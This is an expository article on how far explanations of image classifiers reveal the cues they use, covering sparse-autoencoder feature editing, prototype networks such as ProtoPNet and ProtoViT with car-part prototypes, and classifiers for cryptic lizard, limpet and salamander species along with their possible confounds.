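Ordinary photographs in which the feature was inactive helped much more than edited pictures. On NABirds with DINOv3, adding these bottom images to the top images raised accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 for adding edited pictures. A researcher who wants to know whether a feature represents blue or barring could therefore start with birds that are blue or barred but not both. Edited pictures are most useful where no such birds exist.

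The gains are small enough for chance to matter. With 5,000 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.65 points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because five pairs share each feature. In two smaller checks, each with 200 features from NABirds and DINOv3, the judge scored 70.6% and 63.4% using what seem to be the same kind of top images, so the choice of features can evidently shift the score by several points. Still, the main test used the same pairs for every explanation, and the edited pictures helped on all three fine-grained datasets with both encoders, so the gains are hard to attribute to chance.

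The written descriptions did worst in the main test, although the same model wrote them. Pictures may have done better partly because a judge can compare two photographs directly, without working out what the feature means. Even with all the evidence, the judge scored 74.8%, choosing the wrong photograph about a quarter of the time.

### Changes that don't survive in the picture

Gu and colleagues also tested whether an edited picture contains the change they had made to the activation. They put the picture back through the encoder and measured the feature again. For single patch features, the value moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. A change seen in one edited picture may therefore come from the decoder rather than the feature. For example, if white tails are often spread in the decoder's training photographs, the decoder might spread a tail that the feature had only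 made whiter.

Results were better for features of the summary token, which is also what Stevens and colleagues' classifier reads. The decoder cannot use this token, so Gu and colleagues traced each of its features back to patch features. They first calculated the gradient $g_p$, which measures how a small change in the activation of patch $p$ would affect the summary feature. They then ranked the patch features by

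$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \left| z_{p,k}\; g_p \cdot w_k \right|$$

A patch feature ranks highly if it is active in the picture and strengthening it would have a large effect. Changing many of the top-ranked features together moved the summary feature in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases.

As a control, they compared the top-ranked patch features with randomly chosen ones that were also active in the picture. The top-ranked features changed the summary feature by an average of 7.70, compared with 0.23 for the random ones. The top-ranked features also changed the patches about four times as much, but their effect relative to the size of that change was still almost ten times as large. The Blue Jay experiment lacks this kind of comparison.

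When the team followed the gradient directly, without using the autoencoder's features, the summary feature rose by 342.5 inside the model but fell by 18.5 after conversion to a picture and back. Changing the patches by the same amount with a combination of 256 patch features raised it by 99.8 inside the model and by 33.9 after the round trip. A change can therefore have a large effect inside the model without corresponding to anything a bird could look like. It is somewhat reassuring that the single direction in the Blue Jay experiment is closer to the second method, but only a round trip would show whether that change still has an effect after conversion to a picture.

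The pictures don't always separate colour from texture either. Strengthening one summary feature turned a bird's neck from plain brown to grey with black spots. The feature may represent grey and black spots together, as one would expect if the same species has both.

### What the change of name proves

If the feature is correctly named and suitable controls have little effect, the Blue Jay experiment shows that blue feathers contributed to the classifier's answer for that photograph. It doesn't show that blue was the only cue, because if the classifier needs both the blue and the crest to choose Blue Jay, removing either will change the answer. Raising the "blue feathers" feature for a photograph of a Clark's Nutcracker would be a useful second test. If the answer became Blue Jay, blue would be enough to outweigh the nutcracker's other traits, at least in that photograph.

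Suppressing blue is also different from making a bird grey. A grey bird would activate features for grey feathers, but removing the blue feature from a patch leaves an activation that represents neither colour. The model may never have produced such an activation from a real photograph. Lowering "blue feathers" and raising "grey feathers" by a realistic amount would better approximate a real nutcracker.

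RecSAEI doesn't answer these questions, because its tests show what a feature represents but involve no species classifier. The experiments on the four birds test whether a classifier uses the feature. A researcher could combine the two by training a species classifier on DINOv3, suppressing one feature, recording the change in the scores, and decoding the same activations into a picture. If the wing in the picture lost its blue but kept its bars, and the Blue Jay score fell, that would be good evidence that the classifier relies on colour.

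Even then, the result would apply only to the classifier. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes suppressing a feature for blond hair to improve gender classification in photographs of faces. The operation is the same as for the birds, but in that study the researchers treated hair colour as a spurious cue and suppressing it as a fix.

Colour is a more reliable cue for some birds in the table than for others. Blue Jays of both sexes are blue all year, so blue is a sound reason to prefer Blue Jay to Clark's Nutcracker. Only adult male Purple Finches are red, while females and young birds are streaked brown, so a lack of red is not a sound reason to prefer Field Sparrow to Purple Finch. Red also fails to separate male Purple Finches from male House Finches, but CUB has no House Finch category, so training on it does not require a classifier to learn that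 difference. Testing whether the classifier's reliance on red causes errors would require giving it photographs of female Purple Finches and counting how many it labels as sparrows.

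## Birds explained by car parts: what prototype explanations can hide

People named the "blue feathers" feature by looking at the patches where it was most active. Prototype classifiers are meant to reduce this guesswork. They compare parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, called prototypes, and present the matching pairs as the explanation, as in "this wing looks like that wing". In 2025, two researchers replaced the bird prototypes in one such classifier with pieces of cars, and it still named the right species about 85% of the time.

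### Scoring a bird against stored patches

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained on CUB. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of at least 128 numbers. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The network classifies a photograph as follows:

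1. Calculate the squared distance between a prototype and each of the 49 cells, and keep the smallest, $d$.
2. Convert it into a similarity score, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when $d$ is zero:

$$g = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

3. Do the same for every other prototype.
4. Multiply each score by the weight that connects its prototype to a species, and add up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

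Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. A step called projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so researchers can display it as a piece of a real bird. Finally, training adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing those that connect a prototype to other species towards zero.

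In a photograph of a Red-bellied Woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. A hypothetical example shows how such scores decide between two species. Suppose a photograph shows an Indigo Bunting and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. Each species has only two prototypes, and each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

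| Part | Distance to bunting prototype | Score | Distance to grosbeak prototype | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Back | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0.03 | 3.53 |
| Total | | 6.97 | | 4.63 |

The blue back is the best match, so it would come first in a list of the strongest similarities. But the back favours the bunting by only 0.40, while the bill favours it by 1.94. A reader needs the scores for both species to see why the network chose one over the other.

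The design loses little accuracy. ProtoPNet scored between 76.1% and 80.2% on cropped CUB photographs when built on each of six convolutional networks, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the same networks without prototypes.

### Alike in what respect?

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the network classifies images using the comparisons shown in its explanations, whereas most other methods produce explanations after the fact.

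The first two reasons hold by design. The third is less secure, because a cell's numbers can carry information about colour, texture and shape, and the distance combines differences in all three into one number. A matched pair of patches, like a heat map, therefore shows where a cue is but not what it is. If the network matches two patches of white pelican, for example, the reason could be the white neck, the orange bill or the shape of the bill.

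The network may even respond to something people can't see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) misled ProtoPNet with specially made noise and with the faint artefacts of JPEG compression.

### Changing one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed a remedy that amounts to a suppression test for each prototype. They made five altered versions of every photograph. One had different hues, one had weaker colours and one had less contrast. For texture, they used a program that smooths away fine detail, and for shape, they bent the picture along a wave. If $g_{j,k}$ is the similarity between prototype $j$ and photograph $k$, and $\hat g_{i,j,k}$ is the similarity after a change to property $i$, the importance of the property is

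$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k}$$

The researchers measured how well the same patch matched the prototype before and after the change. To describe a prototype in general, they averaged the difference over all training photographs, giving more weight to those that matched the prototype well. Without this weighting, the many photographs that lack the part shown in the prototype would make every property look unimportant.

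In a ProtoPNet that classified 78.3% of the CUB test photographs correctly, saturation and contrast modestly influenced most prototypes. The importance of shape, texture and especially hue varied much more between prototypes. Four white pelican prototypes looked very similar, but they matched one test photograph for different reasons. The first match depended mostly on shape and contrast, the second and fourth on hue, and the third on texture.

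Some explanations differed from what a viewer would guess:

- One prototype showed red webbed feet. A viewer might expect it to match other birds with webbed feet, but hue mattered most and shape mattered little. The closest matches from other species had red feet without webs.
- Another showed a red eye, but hue had little importance. Its closest matches included black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.
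- A prototype of the Spotted Catbird looked green, but it matched a bird of a different colour because of texture, contrast and shape. The spots seem to have mattered more than the green.

The first two cases are the most convincing because the matching birds agree with the measured scores. The pelican is harder to interpret because changing the hue of a picture leaves white almost unchanged. Nauta and colleagues find the importance of hue reasonable because pelicans are white, but the effect must have come mainly from something coloured, such as the orange bill or the water.

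They tuned the five changes so that each moved the network's internal numbers by the same average distance. This helps when comparing prototypes, but the scores can't show whether the network as a whole relies more on hue than on texture, because if it was insensitive to texture, the tuning would have made the smoothing stronger. They also acknowledge that smoothing may affect shape. Their check that the scores generalise is unclear, because they report no significant difference between scores from training and test photographs but give p-values far below 0.001, which would normally indicate a difference.

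### Replacing the bird prototypes

ProtoViT, which Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, introduced, uses a vision transformer. In the version discussed here, a prototype consists of up to four small neighbouring patches. The network finds the best match for each in the new photograph, without using any patch twice, and adds up the similarities:

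$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{p^k \cdot z^k}{\lVert p^k\rVert\,\lVert z^k\rVert}$$

Here $p^k$ holds the numbers for one stored patch and $z^k$ holds those for its match. Each term lies between −1 and 1, so the highest possible total is 4. Ma and colleagues argue that projection onto real training patches is essential, because without projection a prototype is an arbitrary list of numbers that no picture represents.

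Baniecki and Biecek (2025) exploited this step in *Birds look like cars*. They trained ProtoViT on CUB as usual, then ran photographs from a car dataset through it. They replaced each prototype with the numbers for the car patches most similar to it, then retrained the last layer to correct the errors this caused. In a second version, the new prototypes came from 13 bird species not in CUB. The table gives accuracy on the CUB test photographs, averaged over five runs.

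| Vision transformer | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The illustrated examples come from a DeiT-Small model with 85% accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek compare the 85.7% in the last row with the 85.8% that Ma and colleagues originally reported. Baniecki and Biecek's own unmodified model reached 87.2%, so using car prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in that case, and by 6.7 points for the smallest network.

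Car parts can work as prototypes for birds because a prototype only has to be a useful reference point. One can locate a house from its distances to three radio masts, although none of the masts looks like a house. Similarly, ProtoViT measures an image's similarity to 2,000 prototypes, and its last layer can learn which combinations of scores go with each species.

Some of the matches look plausible. One prototype linked black wings to black car doors, and another linked orange plumage to orange paint. For a Least Auklet, the strongest evidence was the similarity of its eye to a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. In two photographs of Lazuli Buntings, the match between blue plumage and blue car parts contributed most. In other examples, red birds matched red cars.

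### Seeing what one expects to see

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that visual confirmation bias can hide such problems. Someone shown two patches and told they are alike will look for a resemblance and usually find one. With two bird wings, the resemblance is so easy to find that few people would ask whether the network used it. Comparing a bird with a car part makes it obvious that they are assuming it did.

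Baniecki and Biecek infer that the altered model relies on colour by looking at matched patches, but they warn that their readings of the prototypes are only a biased approximation of what the model learned. Blue alone also can't explain how the model recognises the Lazuli Bunting, because CUB includes two other species with blue males, the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak. The model must have used something else to tell them apart, even if blue contributed most to the score.

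Their second concern is redundant prototypes. Suppose two nearly identical prototypes both have a similarity of 3. If their weights are 2 and −1, they add 3 points to a species' score. Weights of 1 and 0 would add the same amount. In the first case, one blue patch appears to be strong evidence for the species and a nearly identical patch appears to be evidence against it, although neither impression means much. The altered model had contradictory weights of this kind for the Pine Grosbeak. Redundancy also occurs without manipulation. Among 9,000 pairs of prototypes for the same species, Nauta and colleagues found 63 identical pairs and 93 nearly identical ones.

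### What the cars don't show

The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary ProtoViT matches birds by colour alone. Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the model and deliberately changed its prototypes and last layer, whereas ordinary projection takes each prototype from a photograph of the right species. Anyone who inspected the altered model would probably notice the cars, although small patches make this harder. The version with other bird species is more worrying in practice, because its prototypes would look normal to most people.

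The result does show that prototypes can be meaningless even when the model is accurate and the explanation describes its arithmetic faithfully. The altered model still compares patches, weights the similarities and adds them up, so the first two of the survey's three reasons still apply to it, but the third does not.

Explanations can also leave out the cue that changed the answer. PIP-Net, another prototype classifier, has no projection step, so Baniecki and Biecek attacked it differently, using photographs of skin lesions. They retrained it to change its diagnosis when a small mark appeared in a corner, while keeping the explanation close to the original. In one version, the mark changed 91.0% of the diagnoses, and accuracy on unmarked photographs fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. Looking through the prototypes beforehand wouldn't have exposed the problem, because none of the pictures used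 to display them contained the mark.

### Later designs and the case for prototypes

Prototype matches in ordinary models are usually sensible, but we can't tell from them whether the network used colour, texture or shape. Chen and colleagues found that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same part of the bird, mostly from the same species, and birds of one species tend to share all three features.

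Two later designs try to make that clearer. One is ProtoConcepts, which *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Each of its prototypes covers a small region of the network's internal space instead of a single point. All the training patches in that region count as equally similar to the prototype, so a viewer can look for what they share. For a male Ruby-throated Hummingbird, the single patch from ProtoPNet suggested that the red throat was important. The group of patches from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader concept that included the grey head and the transition to a white breast.

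In a user study, people saw explanations for a model's two most likely species and were asked which one it had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a real improvement, but the study measured whether people could predict the model's answer, not whether they could identify the cue it used. The ProtoConcepts paper acknowledges that viewers still have to work out what the patches have in common.

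In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) object that even a measured statement such as "colour is important" leaves open which colour. One branch of their model receives only a greyscale picture, and the other assesses the colour of each point in a shrunken picture separately. The model multiplies the two results, so a part scores well only if both branches find a match. The explanation shows a grey patch beside a bar of colours. In a similar user study, people were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net.

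They also changed the hues of the CUB photographs while preserving brightness.

| Model | Original photographs | Changed hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The greyscale branch was bound to score about the same on both sets, because the change preserves its input. Its score of 80.3% still shows that a network can identify most CUB photographs without colour. PIP-Net lost 31 points when the colours were wrong, so it depended on colour far more than necessary, although the changed background may account for part of the loss. LucidPPN makes reliance on colour easier to see, but its greyscale branch still combines shape and texture.

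Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models as an alternative. These models first predict named properties, such as CUB's attributes, and then use those properties to predict the species. The models have no stored patches to replace, but Baniecki and Biecek did not attack them in these experiments, so their advantage is still inferred mostly from their design.

### Matching plumage or matching colour

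Changing the hue can't separate a match of plumage from a match of colour alone. If a prototype responds only to blue, its similarity score will fall when the wing turns green. If it needs both blue and black barring, the score will fall as well. A second edit has to keep the colour and remove the pattern. For a prototype taken from a barred blue wing, one would expect these results:

| Patch in the test photograph | Prototype matches colour only | Prototype matches pattern only | Prototype needs both |
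|---|---|---|---|
| Original wing | High | High | High |
| Wing with changed hue and the same barring | Low | High | Low |
| Wing with the same blue and no barring | High | Low | Low |
| Blue car door | High | Low | Low |

The last row reverses the car experiment. The researcher would leave an ordinary ProtoViT and its bird prototypes unchanged, and paste a piece of blue car over the wing in a test photograph. If the car piece matched the prototype as closely as the real wing did, colour would be enough for that match.

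A low similarity score could also mean that the pasting itself disrupts the network's response. To check this, the researcher could paste in a wing from another bird of the same species, which should keep the score high. Recording the species scores after each edit would also help, because a prototype can respond to colour alone and still contribute little to the final answer.

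## Wall lizards and limpets: cues that experts cannot name

A researcher who tests whether a prototype matches blue or barring already suspects those cues. Some species, called cryptic species, look so alike that nobody has a cue to suspect, and biologists identify them by their DNA. A classifier may still tell them apart in photographs, but researchers then have no list of diagnostic traits to compare its cues with.

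### Nine kinds of wall lizard

In *Identification of morphologically cryptic species with computer vision models*, Pinho, Kaliontzopoulou and colleagues (2022) trained networks on nine closely related groups of wall lizards (genus *Podarcis*) from the Iberian Peninsula and North Africa. Seven of the groups are species, and the other two are branches of an eighth, *P. vaucheri*. Lizards of the same species vary so much that the differences between species are often hard to see.

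The team had photographs from 2005 to 2015 in two views, the whole body from above and a close-up of the side of the head. They separated the photographs by sex because males and females look different, which gave four sets of 932 to 1,101 pictures each. The smallest class had only 31 pictures in each of the female sets.

The easier of the two tasks was to separate *P. bocagei* from *P. lusitanicus*, with 244 to 313 pictures per set. These species live on the same walls in north-western Iberia. Experts can tell them apart because *P. lusitanicus* is smaller and less green, with a flatter head. The harder task used all nine groups.

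For each task and set, the team trained three convolutional designs: Inception V3, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet V2. They divided the pictures into five parts, using three for training, one for choosing the best version of the network and one for testing, and rotated the parts so that every picture was used for testing once. They averaged the probabilities from all three designs and both views of each lizard. The last column of the table shows the score for always naming the most common group.

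| Task | Single networks | Six networks combined | Most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two species, males | 92.2–94.8% | 97.1% | 68% |
| Two species, females | 87.3–93.5% | 95.9% | 69% |
| Nine groups, males | 82.8–85.3% | 93.5% | 20% |
| Nine groups, females | 76.3–81.9% | 91.2% | 22% |

An earlier study that used body measurements and scale counts had classified only 56.6% of males and 51.7% of females correctly, though its groups were slightly different. Most surprisingly, the combined networks misclassified at most 7.9% of either *P. lusitanicus* or *P. guadarramae* as the other, although even the most experienced experts can't tell these two species apart by eye. The networks did worst on *P. liolepis*, misclassifying about a third of the females, often as *P. virescens*.

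### The same regions for different species

Pinho and colleagues made Grad-CAM heat maps for the best network in each set. The maps mostly highlighted the lizard rather than the fingers, writing or shadows that remained in some pictures. In the two-species task, the networks often used the middle of the trunk in pictures taken from above and the area around the ear in those taken from the side.

With nine groups, the maps varied widely within each species, and the same regions appeared for different species. For example, the eye area, the top of the head, the snout and the throat appeared about equally often for male *P. bocagei*. The team concludes that the networks probably used different properties of the same regions, but could not tell which properties. Colour, pattern and scale size all remain possible.

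The paper also suggests that the maps show the networks using head height. This is plausible for *P. lusitanicus*, but the maps would show the same bright patch near the ear if the network had used colour. The team also made the maps from training pictures, which a network may recognise by some accidental detail. Maps of test pictures would be better evidence of how it identifies a new lizard.

The team could run more informative tests with the existing photographs. They could train one network on greyscale versions, to see whether it needs colour, and another on silhouettes of the lizards, to see how much information the outline alone contains.

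### Could the networks have recognised the place?

The lizards in each group came from 4 to 21 localities. The team ignored locality when dividing the pictures into training and test sets, so lizards from the same locality could appear in both. If the team photographed those lizards on the same trip, their pictures may also share a camera, a photographer and lighting.

Removing the backgrounds dealt with part of this problem, because many of the original pictures included handwritten labels that a network might have learned to read or at least recognise. But lighting also changes how the lizard itself looks, and a camera's sharpness and colour balance affect the whole picture. The team randomly changed the brightness during training, which makes brightness a less useful cue but does not remove a yellowish cast.

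The species labels make it harder to rule out that the network relied on location. Pinho and colleagues identified the lizards by sequencing mitochondrial DNA at the level of populations, so lizards from the same population would normally share a label. A network could therefore get the species right by recognising the population. It might do this from the lizards themselves or from something else in the photographs, since neighbouring lizards are often related and may share a local colour or pattern that other members of their species lack.

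This matters less for *P. bocagei* and *P. lusitanicus*, because they live side by side. If many of the localities supplied both species, location would not identify the species, but the paper doesn't report how many did. Location often helps identify most of the other groups, so species and place are more closely linked for them. The most impressive result, on species that experts can't separate, is therefore more open to this doubt than the result on *P. bocagei* and *P. lusitanicus*, which experts can tell apart.

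Some evidence suggests that the lizards' appearance mattered. In the nine-group task, the networks were consistently more accurate on males, which also differ more between species. Sex should have made little difference if the networks had recognised only cameras and lighting. However, the male sets were somewhat larger, which could also explain the higher accuracy. The networks confused similar species in both sexes, so the team infers that they used some traits common to males and females. This evidence is weaker, because males and females could also share cues from the place or camera.

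With this split, the networks could identify pictures they hadn't seen, so they hadn't simply memorised the training set. To rule out place as a cue, the team would also have to keep whole localities out of training, as in the tests on new camera traps. That would be difficult for a group with only four localities, but the photographs are public, so someone could try it for the groups with more.

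### Northern and southern limpets

In *Genes, shells, and AI*, Hollister, Paz-García and colleagues looked for differences within four species of limpet from the coasts of California and Baja California. Each species has a northern and a southern clade (a genetically distinct branch), and nobody had reported a visible difference between the two.

The team photographed 2,667 dry shells from above and below, on a black background with the same camera, distance and lighting. For each species and view, they trained a VGG-16 network 100 times. Each run drew 120 shells per clade for training and 30 for choosing settings, and tested the network on the rest. They allowed at most 100 shells per location into the training pool to keep any one beach from dominating.

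They scored the networks by F1, the measure from the beetle experiment, and reported the median of the 100 runs. The highest median was 0.96, for *Lottia strigatella* seen from above. *Fissurella volcano*, a limpet with a hole called a keyhole at the top of its shell, reached 0.93 from below. The owl limpet, *Lottia gigantea*, reached only 0.58 from above, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. The team suggests that its clades separated more recently, and its shells are often badly eroded.

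Repeating the training is useful because one lucky split of the shells can give a misleading score. For *Lottia conus* seen from above, the best and worst runs differed by 0.45. But all 100 runs used the same shells from the same beaches, so their spread doesn't show how much the score would change on a new beach.

### What the mixed groups rule out

As a control, Hollister and colleagues trained the same networks on two artificial groups, each containing equal numbers of northern and southern shells. The median F1 fell to about 0.50 for every species and view.

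The artificial groups are a useful check because a network with millions of parameters can learn arbitrary labels for its training pictures. If pictures of the same shell had mistakenly ended up in both the training and test sets, the network could have scored well on these groups by memorizing the shells. It did not score well on them, so the high scores for the real clades must come from something that differs between northern and southern shells.

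The paper also argues that if the networks had relied on differences in imaging, they would have done about equally well on the real and the mixed groups. That is true only of differences unrelated to the clades. Suppose all the northern shells had a faint layer of dust and the southern ones had none. A network could separate the clades perfectly by the dust. In the mixed groups, half the shells on each side would be dusty, so the same network would score 50%, just as it would if it had relied on a real trait.

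A better control for place would compare shells of one clade from two groups of beaches. The table shows the expected results of each comparison.

| What the network uses | North against south | Mixed groups | Two groups of northern beaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait of the clade | High | Chance | Chance |
| Dust or wear that varies by beach | High | Chance | High |
| Copies of test shells in the training set | High | High | High |

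A high score in the last column could also come from a real difference between local populations, but it would still be a warning sign that the network can recognise places.

The standardised photographs make the limpet results less vulnerable to this problem than the lizard results. But some shells came from a museum and others from recent fieldwork, so their surfaces may differ slightly. For *F. volcano* and *L. conus*, both sources supplied shells from both clades, so a classifier could not have identified the clade perfectly from the source alone.

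### From a bright patch to a measurement

Heat maps for *F. volcano* consistently highlighted the keyhole. The team then used a separate program to trace each keyhole, scaled the outlines to the same length, and measured their shape. Two of the five measurements were

$$\text{circularity} = \frac{4\pi \times \text{area}}{\text{perimeter}^2}, \qquad \text{solidity} = \frac{\text{area}}{\text{area of the convex hull}}$$

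A circle has a circularity of 1, and a square has a circularity of 0.79. The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make around the outline, so dents in the outline lower the solidity.

All five measurements differed significantly between the clades. The northern keyholes were less circular and more indented, and their average outline was 12% narrower. Averages for individual locations showed the same contrast, and dust on one beach would not make the keyholes narrower at every northern site. These measurements are much better evidence than the heat map because they describe the shells and don't depend on the classifier.

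The network might have used the colour of the keyhole's rim rather than its shape. When the team cropped the pictures to the keyhole, the median F1 fell to about 0.70. They call the keyhole the principal cue, though not the only one. That seems overstated, because the keyhole alone accounts for less than half of the improvement over chance in the view from below. Covering the keyhole and leaving the rest of the shell visible would show how much the network depends on it.

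The measurements also don't show how well the keyhole would identify a single shell. With several hundred shells, a small average difference can be statistically significant even if the two clades overlap almost completely. The owl limpet's clades, for example, differed significantly in two measurements of the whole shell, yet the network could hardly tell them apart. For *F. volcano*, the accuracy of a simple classifier using only the five keyhole measurements would be more useful.

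For *L. conus*, the maps highlighted the tips of the ridges at the shell's edge, and measurements confirmed that the northern shells had more irregular outlines. The method worked least well for *L. strigatella*, the species that the networks classified best. Its maps were diffuse. The clades differed in outline, but the team suspects that the networks also used an unidentified cue that the outline doesn't capture, such as colour bands or surface pattern.

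It is also unknown whether the narrow keyholes are inherited. In a related limpet, the keyhole is narrower in the cooler part of the range, so water temperature might produce the difference in *F. volcano* as the shell grows. If so, northern keyholes could change as the sea warms without any change in the clade's genes, and their shape would not reliably identify the clade.

### Thirty-one salamanders and two phones

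The Japanese giant salamander is threatened partly because it interbreeds with Chinese giant salamanders that people brought to Japan. In *Identification of hybrids between the Japanese giant salamander (Andrias japonicus) and Chinese giant salamander*, Takaya, Taguchi and Ise (2023) trained a network to detect the hybrids and reported 100% accuracy.

The study had 11 native salamanders and 20 hybrids. The network trained on five of each and was tested on the remaining six natives and 15 hybrids. The 100% refers to 1,881 test pictures, which were stills taken at ten per second from short videos of those 21 animals. Successive stills of one salamander's head are nearly identical, so 21 is the better sample size for judging the result. If the network were wrong about 13% of salamanders, it would still get 21 in a row right about one time in 20.

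A bigger problem is that the team filmed all the natives on 20 August 2022 with an iPhone 11, and all the hybrids on 19 November with an iPhone SE. The network could have scored 100% by recognising the phone or the autumn light. Testing it on new animals doesn't rule this out, because the team filmed each group's test animals on the same day and with the same phone as its training animals.

The heat maps highlighted large black spots on the natives' heads and broad pale areas on the hybrids'. Experts use these spots, and Takaya and colleagues conclude that the network learned to use them too. That may be true, but the pictures were cropped to the head, so the maps had little else to highlight. A difference in colour or sharpness between phones would also affect the spots.

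The paper acknowledges the small sample and suggests that filming the training and test animals on the same day may have helped. It doesn't discuss the different filming dates and phones used for natives and hybrids. Filming both kinds of salamander with both phones on one day would have removed this cue with almost no extra effort.

### General models and look-alike species

These networks were trained on photographs of the species they had to identify. General models have learned about many species from other photographs, so they can be tested on these species without further training.

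For *CrypticBio*, Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren (2025) assembled 166 million photographs of 67,000 species. They grouped species that users of the nature-recording site iNaturalist had mistaken for one another before correcting the identification. This standard is looser than the one for the lizards, and the group for the common daisy includes red clover. They tested four encoders that match pictures to species names. The best score was 58.9% on a selection of 158 common species and their look-alikes, and 52.4% on a selection of 37 that included endangered species.

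On the wall lizard photographs, the four encoders scored between 14.1% and 25.8%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine groups. The networks that Pinho and colleagues trained did far better, but the comparison doesn't show why. Those networks may have learned subtle traits that the general encoders missed, or peculiarities of this collection of photographs. Or the encoders may capture the relevant traits but fail to match them to the right names.

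Adding the location of each photograph raised one encoder's accuracy from 58.9% to 61.9% on the common species, but slightly lowered it on the selection with endangered species, perhaps because the source websites deliberately blur their coordinates. Manolache and colleagues acknowledge that location may partly reflect where people take photographs. They argue that this can't explain the whole gain because they drew the test pictures at random. But a random sample has the same uneven coverage as the full collection, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from where people take photographs.

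Bio-VQA, a newer benchmark, covers organisms from ten broad groups. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used it to test 18 general models that answer questions about pictures, and compared them with BioCLIP 2, the encoder from the camera-trap study. BioCLIP 2 identified 54.5% of the species. When the answer was the full scientific name, it got 54.4% right, and the best general model got 26.9%.

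BioCLIP 2 had two advantages over the general models in this comparison. It chose from a list of names, while they had to produce the name themselves, and it had trained on the collection that supplied the pictures. Rayeed and colleagues therefore treat BioCLIP 2's score as an optimistic upper bound.

The benchmark also includes species that don't look alike. BioCLIP 2 got the genus right for 69.1% of the pictures. Assuming it had the genus right whenever it had the scientific name right, only about a third of its mistakes confused species of the same genus. Its 54.5% accuracy on scientific names therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to recognise thousands of organisms, and is weak evidence of how well it would separate two lizard species that experts can't tell apart.

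### From an unnamed cue to a tested trait

When a classifier separates two cryptic species, it gives biologists a reason to look for a visible difference. The following steps would show whether there is one and whether the classifier uses it:

1. Test the classifier on localities and cameras absent from training. Also train it to separate groups of places within one species, to see how easily it can recognise a place.
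2. Make heat maps for many correctly classified test pictures. Classify the highlighted region alone, then the rest of the animal with that region covered.
3. Change colour, fine pattern and outline separately within the region, and record which change lowers accuracy.
4. Measure the suspected property on new specimens, without knowing their species, and calculate how many of them it identifies correctly by itself.
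5. Edit only that property in photographs and check whether the classifier's answer changes in the expected direction.
6. Compare the property across ages, sexes, seasons and environments. For a trait such as the keyhole, raise both clades in water of the same temperature.

The limpet study went furthest. It carried out a partial version of the second step and measured the shells it already had. The lizard study located regions but did not test them.

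The search may also fail because the classifier combines many small differences, none of which would be enough to identify a lizard. Biologists could still use such a classifier if it agreed with DNA tests at new sites. They would have to keep checking it against DNA as they moved to new populations, because they wouldn't know which change in the lizards might cause it to fail.
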